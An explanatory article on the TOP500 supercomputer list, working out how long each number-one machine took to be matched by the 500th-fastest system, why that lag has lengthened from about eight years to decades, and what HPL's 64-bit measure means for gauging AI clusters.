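# How long the world's fastest supercomputer takes to become the 500th fastest, and what this implies for AI compute

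## How the TOP500 ranks supercomputers

The TOP500 is a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners or builders have submitted a measured speed. It has come out every June and November since 1993. A supercomputer here is a large number of processors wired together to work on one problem at once, and its speed is the number of arithmetic operations it completes per second.

Faster machines eventually push every number-one supercomputer down the TOP500 list, until the computer in 500th place is as fast as the old leader was at its debut. For the early number-one machines, this took roughly six to eight years. A dependable figure could help people estimate how long the largest AI clusters (groups of networked chips that train and run AI models) will continue to belong to a handful of companies. But the TOP500 ranks machines by a single measure, and whether its history applies to AI depends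 a good deal on what that measure is.

### Why 500 places

From 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim published yearly counts of the vector computers that each big manufacturer had installed, according to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*. A vector computer applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. In the mid-1980s, "supercomputer" meant a vector computer, so a count was enough. By the end of the decade, a count that gave every machine equal weight meant very little. Smaller vector machines had come on the market, and firms such as Thinking Machines and Intel were selling massively parallel computers, which join hundreds or thousands of simpler processors, as Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) recount in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*.

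Any fixed minimum speed for supercomputers would go out of date as computers got faster. On the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, the 500th machine ran at about 0.42 gigaflop/s (a gigaflop/s is 10⁹ floating-point operations per second, that is, additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part). The leader, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Jack Dongarra, who has worked on the list since that first edition, puts his own laptop at 426 gigaflop/s in *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, a set of slides from 2026. That is about a thousand times the speed of the 500th machine and about seven times the speed of the leader.

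Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier spent two years trying out measures, then decided to list a fixed number of systems rather than set a minimum speed. They chose 500 because they knew they could find at least that many machines that qualified. Because the number of places is fixed, the speed of the 500th system, the entry level, rises as the market moves to faster machines. This rise makes it possible to measure how long the fastest system takes to become the 500th fastest.

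The editors accept only measured speeds, to keep out what Strohmaier and colleagues call "unsubstantiated and often outlandish" estimates for machines that did not run reliably or did not exist. Entrants all run the same test and submit their results. Entry is voluntary, and many large machines never appear on the list (The Next Platform, 2025).

The TOP500 uses the Linpack benchmark, which was chosen mostly because it had far more results on record in the early 1990s than any other. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks imitated real applications more closely, but the available results would have ranked no more than 40 percent of the systems. The current version of Linpack, High Performance Linpack (HPL), lets the problem grow with the machine, so the same test suits computers of vastly different sizes.

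### What HPL computes

HPL solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n table of known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers, and x is the column of n unknowns. The table is dense, meaning that almost none of its entries are zero.

Whoever runs the test picks n, usually about as large as the memory will hold, and the program fills A and b with random numbers. It then eliminates the unknowns one at a time, much as pupils do at school. Take two equations:

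2x + 3y = 13
4x + 2y = 14

The program finds the largest coefficient in the first column, here the 4, and uses that row to eliminate x from the other. This choice of row, called partial pivoting, keeps rounding errors from growing. Subtracting half of the lower equation from the upper one leaves 2y = 6, so y = 3, and substituting that back gives x = 2. In a large system, the program repeats this step for each column until it has rewritten A, with its rows reordered, as the product of two triangular tables, L and U. L holds the multipliers, such as the half above, and U holds the equations that remain. The program then finds the solution with two passes of substitution and checks that it fits the original equations.

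The operation count follows from the procedure. Clearing the first column changes about n² numbers, at one multiplication and one subtraction each, so it takes about 2n² operations. The next column leaves a slightly smaller table to change, and so on down to nothing. Those shrinking squares add up to (2/3)n³, and the substitutions contribute about 2n² more:

operations ≈ (2/3)n³ + 2n²
speed = operations ÷ run time

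The best speed a machine reaches this way is its Rmax, and Rmax decides its rank.

With n = 100, the size used in an early form of the benchmark, the formula gives 666,667 + 20,000 = 686,667 operations, which agrees with the "almost 700,000" in *The LINPACK Benchmark*. A computer that finishes in a hundredth of a second performs 68.7 million operations per second. Doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about eight.

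The same calculation works for LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) record n = 37,647,359 and an Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), which gives 3.56 × 10²² operations and a run of about four and a half hours. The table A alone takes up about 11 petabytes of memory. The 2n² term, which was 3 percent of the work at n = 100, accounts for about a thousandth of a second of the running time.

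Speed is calculated by dividing a fixed operation count, (2/3)n³, by the running time, so a program that used fewer operations would finish early and still get credit for the full count. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore rules out Strassen's method, which multiplies tables of numbers in fewer steps than the ordinary procedure. It also rules out solving the system in low precision and refining the answer afterwards, and imitating high-precision arithmetic in software. As a side effect, the list tracks progress in machines but not in algorithms.

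Rmax is always lower than the theoretical peak, Rpeak, which is the number of operations the processors could complete per clock cycle multiplied by the clock rate. No real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy, because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak, while Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, reaches only 51 percent. These differences can affect the ranking. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher peak than LineShine (2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736) but ranks below it.

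HPL scores no longer correlate strongly with the performance of real applications, according to Dongarra's slides. Simulations of climate or combustion mostly involve sparse tables, which are full of zeros, and fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic. On HPCG, a companion benchmark that tests this kind of work, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second), or 1 percent of its Rmax.

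In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues, Dongarra among them, took a milder view. They compared the number-one machines with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for the performance of scientific applications. The applications averaged about half the Linpack speed of the leading machine, and the two series had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially for twenty years will correlate closely. The growth rates are more persuasive, with Linpack speed growing by a factor of 1.89 a year and application speed by 1.85. Agreement on growth matters more than agreement on level when estimating how many years one machine takes to catch another.

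### 64-bit arithmetic and AI

HPL requires 64-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 52 for the digits, enough for about 16 significant decimal figures. Long simulations need this precision because each step builds on the last, so small rounding errors can pile up. The common 16-bit format keeps only 10 bits for the digits, or about three decimal figures, so π becomes 3.14 instead of 3.141592653589793.

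Neural networks can use shorter numbers. Training adjusts billions of numbers in small, noisy steps, so an error in the fourth significant digit of one of them rarely matters. Shorter numbers save a lot of memory and data traffic between chips, and they make arithmetic faster. Some AI work now uses 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers.

Chip makers have followed the money. Dongarra's slides give peak speeds for three generations of Nvidia's accelerators, the chips that do the bulk of the arithmetic in most AI clusters and in many supercomputers (a teraflop/s is 10¹² operations per second):

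| Generation | 64-bit, teraflop/s | 16-bit, teraflop/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H200) | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Vera Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

Replacing a data centre's Hopper chips with the same number of Vera Rubin chips would quadruple its peak speed at AI work but halve its peak speed on the arithmetic that HPL uses. Rmax is therefore an increasingly poor measure of an AI cluster's performance.

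The HPL-MxP benchmark takes advantage of the faster low-precision arithmetic. It uses low precision for the part of the calculation that takes on the order of n³ operations, then restores 64-bit accuracy with a few rounds of correction that take only about n² operations each. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflop/s on this test, 9.6 times its HPL result. LineShine, which has no accelerators, reaches only 3.6 times its HPL result and drops to fourth place. A SoftBank machine with Nvidia's Blackwell chips reaches 24 times its HPL result.

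### Three curves on a logarithmic scale

Three curves summarise the list's history: the Rmax of number one, the Rmax of number 500, and the sum of all 500. The number-one curve rises in steps because a single machine can lead for years. Japan's Earth Simulator entered the list in June 2002 almost five times as fast as the previous number one and, according to TOP500, stayed on top for five lists. The number-500 curve is smoother because it depends on hundreds of separate purchases. The sum depends heavily on the fastest machines, and the top ten accounted for 53 percent of it in June 2026.

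All three need a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary graph one metre tall, with LineShine at the top, the CM-5 of 1993 would sit 27 billionths of a metre above the axis. A logarithmic axis gives every multiplication by ten the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 gigaflop/s is as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

On such an axis, constant growth is a straight line. Strohmaier and colleagues found that performance on the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. A machine class that starts at 1 gigaflop/s and grows at that rate develops like this:

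| Year | Speed, gigaflop/s | Height on a logarithmic axis (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 49 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 177 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 646 | 2.81 |

The speeds in the middle column increase by larger and larger amounts, while the heights in the right column increase by a constant 0.56 every two years. If the growth rate falls, the line bends visibly.

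On the graph, the vertical distance between the number-one and number-500 curves represents the ratio of their speeds. The lag is the horizontal distance, in years, from the point where a machine first took the lead to the point where the number-500 curve reaches the same height.

### The list in November 2026

The newest list came out on 16 November 2026. The top ten had not changed since June, and TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the leading five in this order:

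| Rank | System | Location | Rmax, exaflop/s | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | Livermore, United States | 1.809 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, United States | 1.353 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, United States | 1.012 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 82% |

These are the only five machines on the list at or above one exaflop/s. They supply 38 percent of the list's total performance, which is 19.57 exaflop/s according to *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews.

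The entry level was 2.857 petaflop/s, up 7.3 percent from June, so LineShine is about 770 times as fast as the 500th machine. Sixteen years earlier, in November 2010, China's Tianhe-1A took first place with 2.57 petaflop/s. The slowest computer on today's list is only 11 percent faster than that, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that the fastest supercomputer becomes the 500th fastest in six to eight years.

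## How many years each number-one machine took to be matched by number 500

Twenty-two machines have led the TOP500 since 1993, and number 500 has so far matched twelve of them. Each lag starts when the machine first ranked number one and uses its speed at that time.

The CM-5, the first number-one machine, entered the list at 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993. The 500th system had reached only 55.1 gigaflop/s by November 2000, but it reached 67.8 in June 2001, so the lag is eight years. The lists are alternately five and seven months apart, but each interval counts as half a year.

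Most of the debut speeds below appear in TOP500's histories of former leaders and in R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015). The entry levels, meaning the speeds of the 500th system, come from each TOP500 list. Where the 500th system has not yet matched a leader, the fourth column compares the leader's debut speed with the November 2026 entry level of 2.857 petaflop/s, and the last column gives the wait so far.

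| Machine | First list at number one | Rmax at debut | First list to match it (entry level) | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5, United States | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | June 2001 (67.8) | 8.0 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel, Japan | November 1993 | 124.2 gigaflop/s | June 2002 (134) | 8.5 |
| Paragon XP/S 140, United States | June 1994 | 143.4 gigaflop/s | November 2002 (196) | 8.5 |
| SR2201, Japan | June 1996 | 232.4 gigaflop/s | June 2003 (245) | 7.0 |
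| CP-PACS, Japan | November 1996 | 368.2 gigaflop/s | November 2003 (403) | 7.0 |
| ASCI Red, United States | June 1997 | 1.068 teraflop/s | June 2005 (1.17) | 8.0 |
| ASCI White, United States | November 2000 | 4.94 teraflop/s | November 2007 (5.9) | 7.0 |
| Earth Simulator, Japan | June 2002 | 35.86 teraflop/s | June 2011 (40.1) | 9.0 |
| BlueGene/L, United States | November 2004 | 70.72 teraflop/s | November 2012 (76.5) | 8.0 |
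| Roadrunner, United States | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflop/s | November 2019 (1.14) | 11.5 |
| Jaguar, United States | November 2009 | 1.759 petaflop/s | June 2023 (1.87) | 13.5 |
| Tianhe-1A, China | November 2010 | 2.57 petaflop/s | November 2025 (2.57) | 15.0 |
| K computer, Japan | June 2011 | 8.16 petaflop/s | none yet (2.9 times entry level) | over 15.5 |
| Sequoia, United States | June 2012 | 16.32 petaflop/s | none yet (5.7 times) | over 14.5 |
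| Titan, United States | November 2012 | 17.6 petaflop/s | none yet (6.2 times) | over 14 |
| Tianhe-2, China | June 2013 | 33.86 petaflop/s | none yet (12 times) | over 13.5 |
| Sunway TaihuLight, China | June 2016 | 93.0 petaflop/s | none yet (33 times) | over 10.5 |
| Summit, United States | June 2018 | 122.3 petaflop/s | none yet (43 times) | over 8.5 |
| Fugaku, Japan | June 2020 | 416 petaflop/s | none yet (146 times) | over 6.5 |
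| Frontier, United States | June 2022 | 1.102 exaflop/s | none yet (386 times) | over 4.5 |
| El Capitan, United States | November 2024 | 1.742 exaflop/s | none yet (610 times) | over 2 |
| LineShine, China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflop/s | none yet (770 times) | over 0.5 |

The nine number-one machines from the CM-5 to BlueGene/L took between seven and nine years to be matched by number 500, with an average of 7.9. The next three took 11.5, 13.5 and 15 years, and the K computer has already gone longer than any of them without being matched.

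Some of the variation among the first nine comes from the size of the jump each machine made. Hitachi's SR2201 was only 1.9 times as fast as the Numerical Wind Tunnel had been two and a half years earlier. The entry level was growing by about that factor every year, so the SR2201 had a fairly small head start, and number 500 matched it in seven years. The Earth Simulator, which made an almost fivefold jump, was matched in nine.

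Head starts cannot explain the later figures, though, because Tianhe-1A had a smaller head start than the CM-5 and took almost twice as long to be matched. When Tianhe-1A took the lead in November 2010, it was 83 times as fast as the 500th system, which ran at 31.1 teraflop/s according to *Top500 Supercomputing List Reveals Computing Trends* (Robb, 2010). The CM-5 had been 141 times as fast as the 500th system in 1993. Tianhe-1A stayed ahead for longer because speeds at the bottom of the list had begun to rise much more slowly.

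### The six-to-eight-year rule

The origin of the rule is hard to trace. It is safest to treat the rule as a summary of the early lists, since anyone could measure it on the TOP500's chart.

That summary is a little low. The first nine number-one machines all took at least seven years, and three took more than eight, so "seven to nine years" would describe them better.

The figures come closer to the rule if the count starts when a machine last ranked first and uses its final speed. ASCI Red, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories, debuted at 1.068 teraflop/s in June 1997. Strohmaier and colleagues list it at 1.338 teraflop/s that November and at 2.38 two years later. It last ranked first in June 2000, and the entry level passed its final speed in November 2006. Counting this way gives 6.5 years instead of eight.

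This method gives lags of 6.5 to 8.5 years for all eight leaders from the CM-5 to the Earth Simulator, and only the Paragon falls outside the six-to-eight-year range. It is a guess that the rule arose this way, but the choice of starting point changes the lag by a year or more for several machines, which is as large as the disagreement between the rule and the table.

Counting from a machine's debut is the better way to measure how long its level of computing power stays exclusive, because no one else has that much power when it debuts. If a machine leads for three years, counting from the end of its lead leaves out those three years of exclusivity.

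By June 2016 the rule had failed on either count. Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos and the first to reach a petaflop/s, had debuted eight years earlier, but the 500th system ran at 286 teraflop/s, little more than a quarter of Roadrunner's original speed.

### Longer waits since Roadrunner

Roadrunner, Jaguar and Tianhe-1A all took the lead within two and a half years of one another, but the entry level took six years to rise from Roadrunner's performance to Tianhe-1A's. By contrast, the first five leaders debuted over three and a half years, and the entry level passed all five in two and a half, between June 2001 and November 2003.

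Roadrunner's result depends partly on timing, because the entry level rose 66 percent in the year to June 2018, which brought it much closer to Roadrunner's speed. It went from 432 teraflop/s in June 2017 to 548 that November (CDRinfo, *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest Supercomputer List*, 2017) and 716 by June 2018 (Strohmaier, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*, 2018).

Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, was only 1.7 times as fast as Roadrunner, but number 500 did not match it until 2023 because growth in the entry level had slowed. The entry level was 1.23 petaflop/s in June 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), and took five years to roughly double to 2.44 petaflop/s.

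Individual machines also move down the list more slowly than they used to. The system ranked 500th in November 2010 had been 305th six months earlier, as Robb noted. The system ranked 500th in June 2026 had been 475th, according to TOP500.

The same change appears in the dates when systems reached round-number speeds, which don't rely on any one machine's exact score. The leader reached a teraflop/s in 1997, a petaflop/s in 2008 and an exaflop/s in 2022. *High-Performance Computing and Responsibly Reckless Algorithms* (Dongarra, 2025) points out that the first thousandfold gain took 11 years and the second took 14. The 500th system reached a teraflop/s in June 2005, eight years after the leader, and a petaflop/s in June 2019, 11 years after. The 500th system would now have to become 350 times faster to reach an exaflop/s.

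If the old rule still held, a leader would sit near 500th place six to eight years after its debut. Recent leaders have been nowhere near it:

- The K computer, at the RIKEN institute in Kobe, was tenth in November 2017, after six and a half years, according to CDRinfo.
- Sequoia, at Livermore, was eighth in June 2018, after six years, in Strohmaier's table.
- Tianhe-2 was sixth in November 2020, after seven and a half years, according to TOP500. An upgrade that raised it from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflop/s had helped.
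- Fugaku, the K computer's successor, is still ninth after six and a half years.

The completed lags probably understate how much the lag has lengthened, because they exclude machines that the 500th system has not yet matched. There are ten of these, and six of them, from the K computer to Summit, have already gone unmatched for more than eight years. The other four are too recent for their age alone to prove anything, although Fugaku would fit the rule only if the entry level rose 146-fold by June 2028.

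The K computer is the next number-one machine for number 500 to match. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) extended the list's past trend to November 2025 and concluded that a machine should by then have needed more than 10 petaflop/s to qualify, which would have been enough to match the K computer's debut. The actual entry level was about a quarter of that projection.

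### How upgrades and the calendar blur the figures

Most leaders got faster after their debut, so each has several speeds that one could call its own. BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Livermore, is the extreme case. Its owners enlarged it three times during a reign of seven lists, and each version has a lag of its own:

| BlueGene/L as of | Rmax, teraflop/s | First list to match it | Years from that version |
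|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | 70.7 | November 2012 | 8.0 |
| June 2005 | 136.8 | November 2014 | 9.5 |
| November 2005 | 280.6 | June 2016 | 10.5 |
| November 2007 | 478.2 | November 2017 | 10.0 |

The debut version belongs with the early machines, while the final version looks more like Roadrunner. The lag therefore began to lengthen somewhat earlier than the central table suggests. A table that mixed debut and final speeds could make the change look sudden or gradual, depending on which speed was used for each machine.

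Jaguar has a similar history. It began in 2005 as a 25-teraflop machine and had grown roughly tenfold by early 2008, according to TOP500. It first took the lead in November 2009, at 1.759 petaflop/s. The central table counts from that date and excludes the smaller computers that had carried the name.

Yearly summaries tend to omit the speed at which a machine debuted. *Fastest supercomputer by year* shows the higher of the top speeds on each year's two lists, so for 2018 it gives 143.5 petaflop/s for Summit, which had entered in June at 122.3.

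Upgrades matter more now than they used to. R&D World records that ASCI White went from 4.9 to 7.2 teraflop/s within two lists of its debut, a gain of almost half. But the entry level was rising so fast when it reached those speeds that the upgrade delayed the match by only one list, from November 2007 to June 2008.

Frontier's score has risen less, by 23 percent, from 1.102 exaflop/s at its debut to the 1.353 given in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). But the entry level rose by only 11 percent over the past year, and at that pace Frontier's gain would add about two years to the time number 500 takes to match it. Even El Capitan's new measurement, which raised its score from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s, would add about four months.

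The slow pace also means that a near miss adds more time to the lag. In June 2019 every system on the list exceeded a petaflop/s for the first time, and the 500th ran at 1.022 petaflop/s. Roadrunner had debuted at 1.026 petaflop/s, so a difference of 0.4 percent makes its lag 11.5 years rather than 11.

Tianhe-1A is an even closer case, because its debut speed and the November 2025 entry level both round to 2.57 petaflop/s. The table counts this as a match. Under a stricter rule, the match would come in June 2026, when the entry level was 2.66 petaflop/s, and the time would be 15.5 years.

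Even without ties, the lags would be imprecise because the list appears only every six months. The 500th-fastest machine may have reached the old leader's speed at any time since the previous list, so each lag could be up to six months too long. This matters when comparing ASCI White with ASCI Red, whose lags differ by one year, but it barely affects the difference between eight years and fifteen.

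### Machines switched off before the 500th system caught up

Former number-one machines rarely stay in service long enough to fall to 500th place. Roadrunner was seventh in November 2010, two and a half years after its debut. Los Alamos switched it off in March 2013, when it was still about 13 times as fast as the 500th system. The 500th system didn't reach Roadrunner's debut speed until more than six years after the shutdown.

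Later number-one machines were also retired before the 500th system matched them. Oak Ridge rebuilt Jaguar into Titan in 2012, 11 years before the 500th system reached Jaguar's speed. Oak Ridge shut down Titan in August 2019, the same month RIKEN shut down the K computer, and Summit was shut down in November 2024. The 500th system has yet to match Titan, K or Summit.

Some former number-one machines missing from the November 2025 list were still fast enough to be on it. Summit, at its final speed of 148.6 petaflop/s, would have ranked 16th, Titan 105th and Sequoia 109th. Of the number-one machines from 2011 to 2018, only Sunway TaihuLight was still on the list, in 24th place, with the same 93 petaflop/s it had in 2016.

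Owners retire machines for reasons such as electricity bills, spare parts and the need for space for a successor, none of which depends on the 500th-fastest computer in the world. Roadrunner served for a little under five years after its debut, Summit for about six and a half, Titan for almost seven and the K computer for eight.

Those working lives are similar to the old six-to-eight-year rule, so the two are easy to confuse. In the 1990s and early 2000s the confusion did little harm, because number 500 matched a leader's speed at about the time its owner was ready to scrap it. Since Roadrunner, a laboratory may still replace its flagship after six or seven years, but most machines on the list remain slower than the discarded one for many more years.

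Retiring a machine does not directly affect the lags in the table, because they compare the entry level with the machine's recorded speed, whether or not it is still running. When a machine leaves the list, though, the entry level falls very slightly, because every system below it moves up one place and the one that would have been 501st gets in.

The computer that matches a former leader can be a very different machine. In November 2025 the 500th-fastest computer was an unnamed Chinese service provider's cluster of Lenovo servers, with 2,800 Intel processors and no accelerators. Tianhe-1A had used 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs to reach the same speed, according to R&D World. The newer machine has less than a seventh as many chips.

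Tianhe-1A, the Chinese flagship of 2010, and the Lenovo cluster are equal only on HPL. According to Robb, Tianhe-1A's processors exchanged data over a custom network about twice as fast as InfiniBand, the usual choice for supercomputers. The Lenovo cluster uses 10-gigabit Ethernet, a common data-centre network. Tianhe-1A might well still be faster on a simulation whose processors have to exchange data constantly.

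## How the lag is calculated from the gap and the growth rate

Two numbers determine the lag: the gap, which is how many times faster the new leader is than the 500th system, and the growth rate of the entry level. Tianhe-1A had a small gap but a long lag, which suggests that the growth rate matters more. We can calculate how much more with a short formula.

### The formula

Suppose a machine takes the lead with speed M when the entry level is E, and the entry level then grows by a constant factor r every year. After one year it is E × r, after two years E × r², and after T years E × r^T. The lag is the value of T at which the entry level reaches M:

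E × r^T = M
r^T = M ÷ E = gap
T = ln(gap) ÷ ln(r)

The last line takes the natural logarithm of both sides, which turns the power into a multiplication. If the gap is a factor of 8 and the entry level doubles every year, T is 3 years, because three doublings multiply the entry level by 8. On a logarithmic graph, the lag is the vertical distance between the two curves divided by the slope of the lower one.

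The lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, so when growth is fast, a much wider gap lengthens the lag only a little. The Earth Simulator was 267 times as fast as the 500th system at its debut in 2002, almost twice the CM-5's gap of 141. At the growth rate of the time, the wider gap added one year to the lag.

The formula uses the leader's speed at its debut, so the speed of later number-one machines doesn't affect its lag. LineShine's arrival, for example, did not change El Capitan's lag. Between June 2020 and June 2026, the speed of number one rose 5.3-fold, from Fugaku's 416 petaflop/s to LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s, while the entry level rose only 2.2-fold. LineShine therefore started with a gap of 826, compared with 338 for Fugaku. At the entry level's recent growth rate, the larger gap adds about seven years to LineShine's lag.

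### Two checks against observed lags

For the early machines, r comes from Strohmaier and colleagues, who found growth of 1.91 a year until 2008. For the CM-5, with speeds in gigaflop/s:

gap = 59.7 ÷ 0.422 ≈ 141
T = ln(141) ÷ ln(1.91) = 4.95 ÷ 0.647 ≈ 7.7 years

The observed lag was eight years, which matches the calculated 7.7 years as closely as the list dates allow. Counting 7.7 years from June 1993 gives early 2001, and the next list came out that June.

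Roadrunner debuted in June 2008 at 1.026 petaflop/s, when the entry level was 9.0 teraflop/s, according to TOP500. Strohmaier and colleagues put the growth of the 500th system after 2008 at 1.55 a year:

gap = 1,026 ÷ 9.0 = 114
T = ln(114) ÷ ln(1.55) = 4.74 ÷ 0.438 ≈ 10.8 years

This calculation points to the June 2019 list, 11 years after the debut. The 500th machine on that list was 0.4 percent too slow, so the observed lag was 11.5 years.

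The growth rate continued to hold after the period covered by the data used to estimate it. Strohmaier and colleagues were writing in 2015, and TOP500 (2018) gives an entry level of 874.8 teraflop/s for November 2018. The entry level had grown from 9.0 teraflop/s ten and a half years earlier, or by a factor of 1.55 a year.

### The gap since 1993

The table shows the gap at five-year intervals and on the latest list. The last column shows how long the 500th system would have taken to close each gap if its performance had always grown at the old rate of 91 percent a year.

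| List | Number one | Its speed | Entry level | Gap | Years to close at 91% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 0.422 gigaflop/s | 141 | 7.7 |
| June 1998 | ASCI Red | 1.338 teraflop/s | about 11 gigaflop/s | about 120 | 7.4 |
| June 2003 | Earth Simulator | 35.86 teraflop/s | 245 gigaflop/s | 146 | 7.7 |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.026 petaflop/s | 9.0 teraflop/s | 114 | 7.3 |
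| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 | 33.86 petaflop/s | 96.6 teraflop/s | 351 | 9.1 |
| June 2018 | Summit | 122.3 petaflop/s | 716 teraflop/s | 171 | 7.9 |
| June 2023 | Frontier | 1.194 exaflop/s | 1.87 petaflop/s | 639 | 10.0 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 770 | 10.3 |

The 1998 entry level is an interpolation between 1993 and 2000, so that row is only approximate.

For the first fifteen years the gap had no clear trend. It has since widened unevenly, because it jumps when a new leader arrives and shrinks while that leader stays on top. Sunway TaihuLight opened a gap of 325 in June 2016. Summit, which replaced it two years later, was only 1.3 times as fast, while the entry level had grown 2.5-fold, so the gap fell to 171. Comparing only 2013 and 2018 would make it look as if the bottom of the list was catching up.

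### How much comes from the gap and how much from slower growth

Since 2020 the entry level has grown far more slowly than in either earlier period. It rose from 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020, the figure in TOP500's announcement of that list, to 2.857 in November 2026. That is a factor of 2.16 in six years, or 1.137 a year. For LineShine, the formula then gives:

T = ln(770) ÷ ln(1.137) ≈ 6.65 ÷ 0.129 ≈ 52 years

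The CM-5's calculated lag was 7.7 years, so the increase is about 44 years. Changing one number at a time separates the two causes:

| Gap | Yearly growth | Lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| 141 (1993) | 91% | 7.7 |
| 770 (2026) | 91% | 10.3 |
| 141 (1993) | 13.7% | 38 |
| 770 (2026) | 13.7% | 52 |

The wider gap alone would have added less than three years to the lag, and slower growth alone would have added about 31. The remaining ten or so years arise because the two effects multiply, so a wider gap adds more time when growth is slow. The wider gap makes the lag 1.34 times as long and slower growth makes it five times as long, so together they make it 6.7 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, slower growth accounts for about 85 percent of the change.

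Slower growth explains the entire increase in the lags that are already complete. Roadrunner debuted 114 times as fast as the 500th system and Tianhe-1A 83 times as fast, both smaller gaps than the CM-5's. At the old growth rate, the 500th system would have caught them in about seven years, but it took 11.5 and 15 years. Wider gaps will lengthen the lags of machines the 500th system has not yet matched, such as the K computer, which debuted 203 times as fast, and Tianhe-2.

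Splitting the lag this way assumes the gap and the growth rate are independent, but they may not be. In his 2018 slides, Strohmaier linked the slowdown since 2013 to owners keeping systems about twice as long and to relatively larger machines at the top. For example, if money moved from mid-sized machines to a few very large ones, the gap would widen and the entry level would rise more slowly.

### Frontier, El Capitan and LineShine

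The same calculation works for any leader still waiting. The simplest way is to divide its debut speed by the current entry level, which gives the distance left to cover. For Frontier this is a factor of 386, and for El Capitan 610. These are the years still to go, counted from November 2026, at five growth rates that the entry level has actually had:

| Yearly growth | Period | Frontier | El Capitan | LineShine |
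|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | until 2008 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 55% | 2008 to 2015 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| 15% | November 2020 to June 2023 | 43 | 46 | 48 |
| 13.7% | November 2020 to November 2026 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
| 11.2% | November 2025 to November 2026 | 56 | 61 | 63 |

If the performance of the 500th system grows 13.7 percent a year, it would match Frontier in about 2073, El Capitan in 2076 and LineShine in 2078. Adding the years since each machine's debut to the years remaining gives total lags of 51 to 52 years.

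The growth rates in the bottom three rows differ by only four percentage points, but they move LineShine's date by 15 years. When growth is slow, ln(r) is nearly equal to the growth rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the lag. When growth is fast, small differences in the rate matter much less. TOP500's *China’s Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot* puts the entry level's growth between 1994 and 2008 at 90 percent a year, while Strohmaier and colleagues put it at 91. That difference changes the CM-5's lag by about three weeks, whereas the difference between 14 and 13 percent changes LineShine's by almost four years.

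Errors in a machine's speed matter far less. TOP500's *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot* gives Frontier's 2022 score as 1.02 exaflop/s, apparently a misprint for 1.102. Using 1.02 would shorten Frontier's calculated lag of 51 years by about seven months.

The top row generously assumes that the entry level immediately goes back to growing 91 percent a year. Even then, Frontier's total lag would be almost 14 years, El Capitan's 12 and LineShine's 11. For LineShine's lag to be eight years, the entry level would have to grow by about 130 percent a year, well above the average rate in the list's fastest period. So none of the three is likely to fit the six-to-eight-year rule.

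### Why 50 years is not a forecast

The 50-year figure is the remaining gap divided by the current growth rate. Reading it as a prediction assumes that a growth rate measured over six years will hold for another fifty, though the list is only 33 years old.

Much shorter extrapolations have already failed. In 2015, applying the formula to Tianhe-1A, with its gap of 83 and the growth rate of 1.55, would have given a lag of ten years and a match around the end of 2020. The entry level was then only half of Tianhe-1A's performance, and it took another five years to match it.

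Strohmaier and colleagues made a similar extrapolation that year. They estimated that performance on the list would grow about 100-fold every 11 years, down from about 1,000-fold. From June 2015 to June 2026, the speed of the top system rose 65-fold, but the entry level rose only 16-fold, from 165 teraflop/s to 2.66 petaflop/s. They had warned that growth would slow further if progress in chips faltered, which a calculation with a constant r can't account for.

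Growth could just as well speed up. The entry level rose by 66 percent in the year to June 2018, when its average annual growth since 2008 was 55 percent. Four years of 66 percent growth would bring the dates for Frontier and its successors forward by about 12 years.

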